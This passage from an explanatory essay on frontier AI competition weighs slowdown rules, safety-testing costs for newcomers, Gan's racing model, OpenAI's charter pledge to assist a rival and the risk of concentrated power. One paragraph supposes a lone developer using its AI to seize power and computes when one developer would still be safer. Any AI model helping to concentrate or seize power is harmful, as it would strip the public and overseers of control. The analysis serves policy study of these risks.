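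Other critics worry about the effect on newcomers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz as warning that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Part of this dispute is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, but in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

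The design of a slowdown determines whether it protects the leaders. If every company could advance by at most 7 index points a year, the leader would stay ahead. If no company could pass a given level until it had adequate safeguards, others could catch up while the leader waited, as happens in Fudenberg and Koh's model when firms pace. Altman and Brockman's plan is closer to the second design, so a leader could lose its advantage.

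The cost of proving safety could still keep newcomers out. A $25 million testing programme is 0.1 percent of a $25 billion training budget but 25 percent of a $100 million one. Governments could reduce this problem by exempting models well below the frontier, or by paying for the tests.

### Fewer developers, more concentrated power

If rivalry is the cause, a government could also try to reduce the number of rivals. In Gan's model, a lone developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. That threshold rises to 5.0 points when there are two developers, 8.3 when there are three and 10.6 when there are four.

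OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), contains a voluntary version of this remedy. OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building AGI first. That would turn two rivals into one project at the most dangerous moment, but only if OpenAI agreed that its competitor was careful and close to succeeding.

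The drawback is that one company, or the government controlling it, could end up with the most powerful technology in the world. OpenAI argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman, in his September reply to Amodei, warned against both losing control of AI and leaving it in the hands of a few. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but it could still be right.

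In Gan's milder scenario, three racing developers have a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a lone developer has about a 4 percent chance. Suppose a lone developer that avoided catastrophe might use its AI to seize power, which would be just as bad, and that three competing developers would never manage to. Having one developer would then be safer only if its chance of seizing power were below about 22 percent. If opportunity drove most of the speed, the lone developer would be less careful than in Gan's scenario, so that threshold would be lower.

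A rule that binds all developers avoids much of this trade-off. In Gan's model, three developers under the rule that is best for them move at the same pace as a lone developer would. They remain separate companies, so they can still compete for customers and expose each other's failures. But whoever enforces the rule gains power, especially if it covers the whole world, and Bostrom sees the same danger in enforcing a pause.
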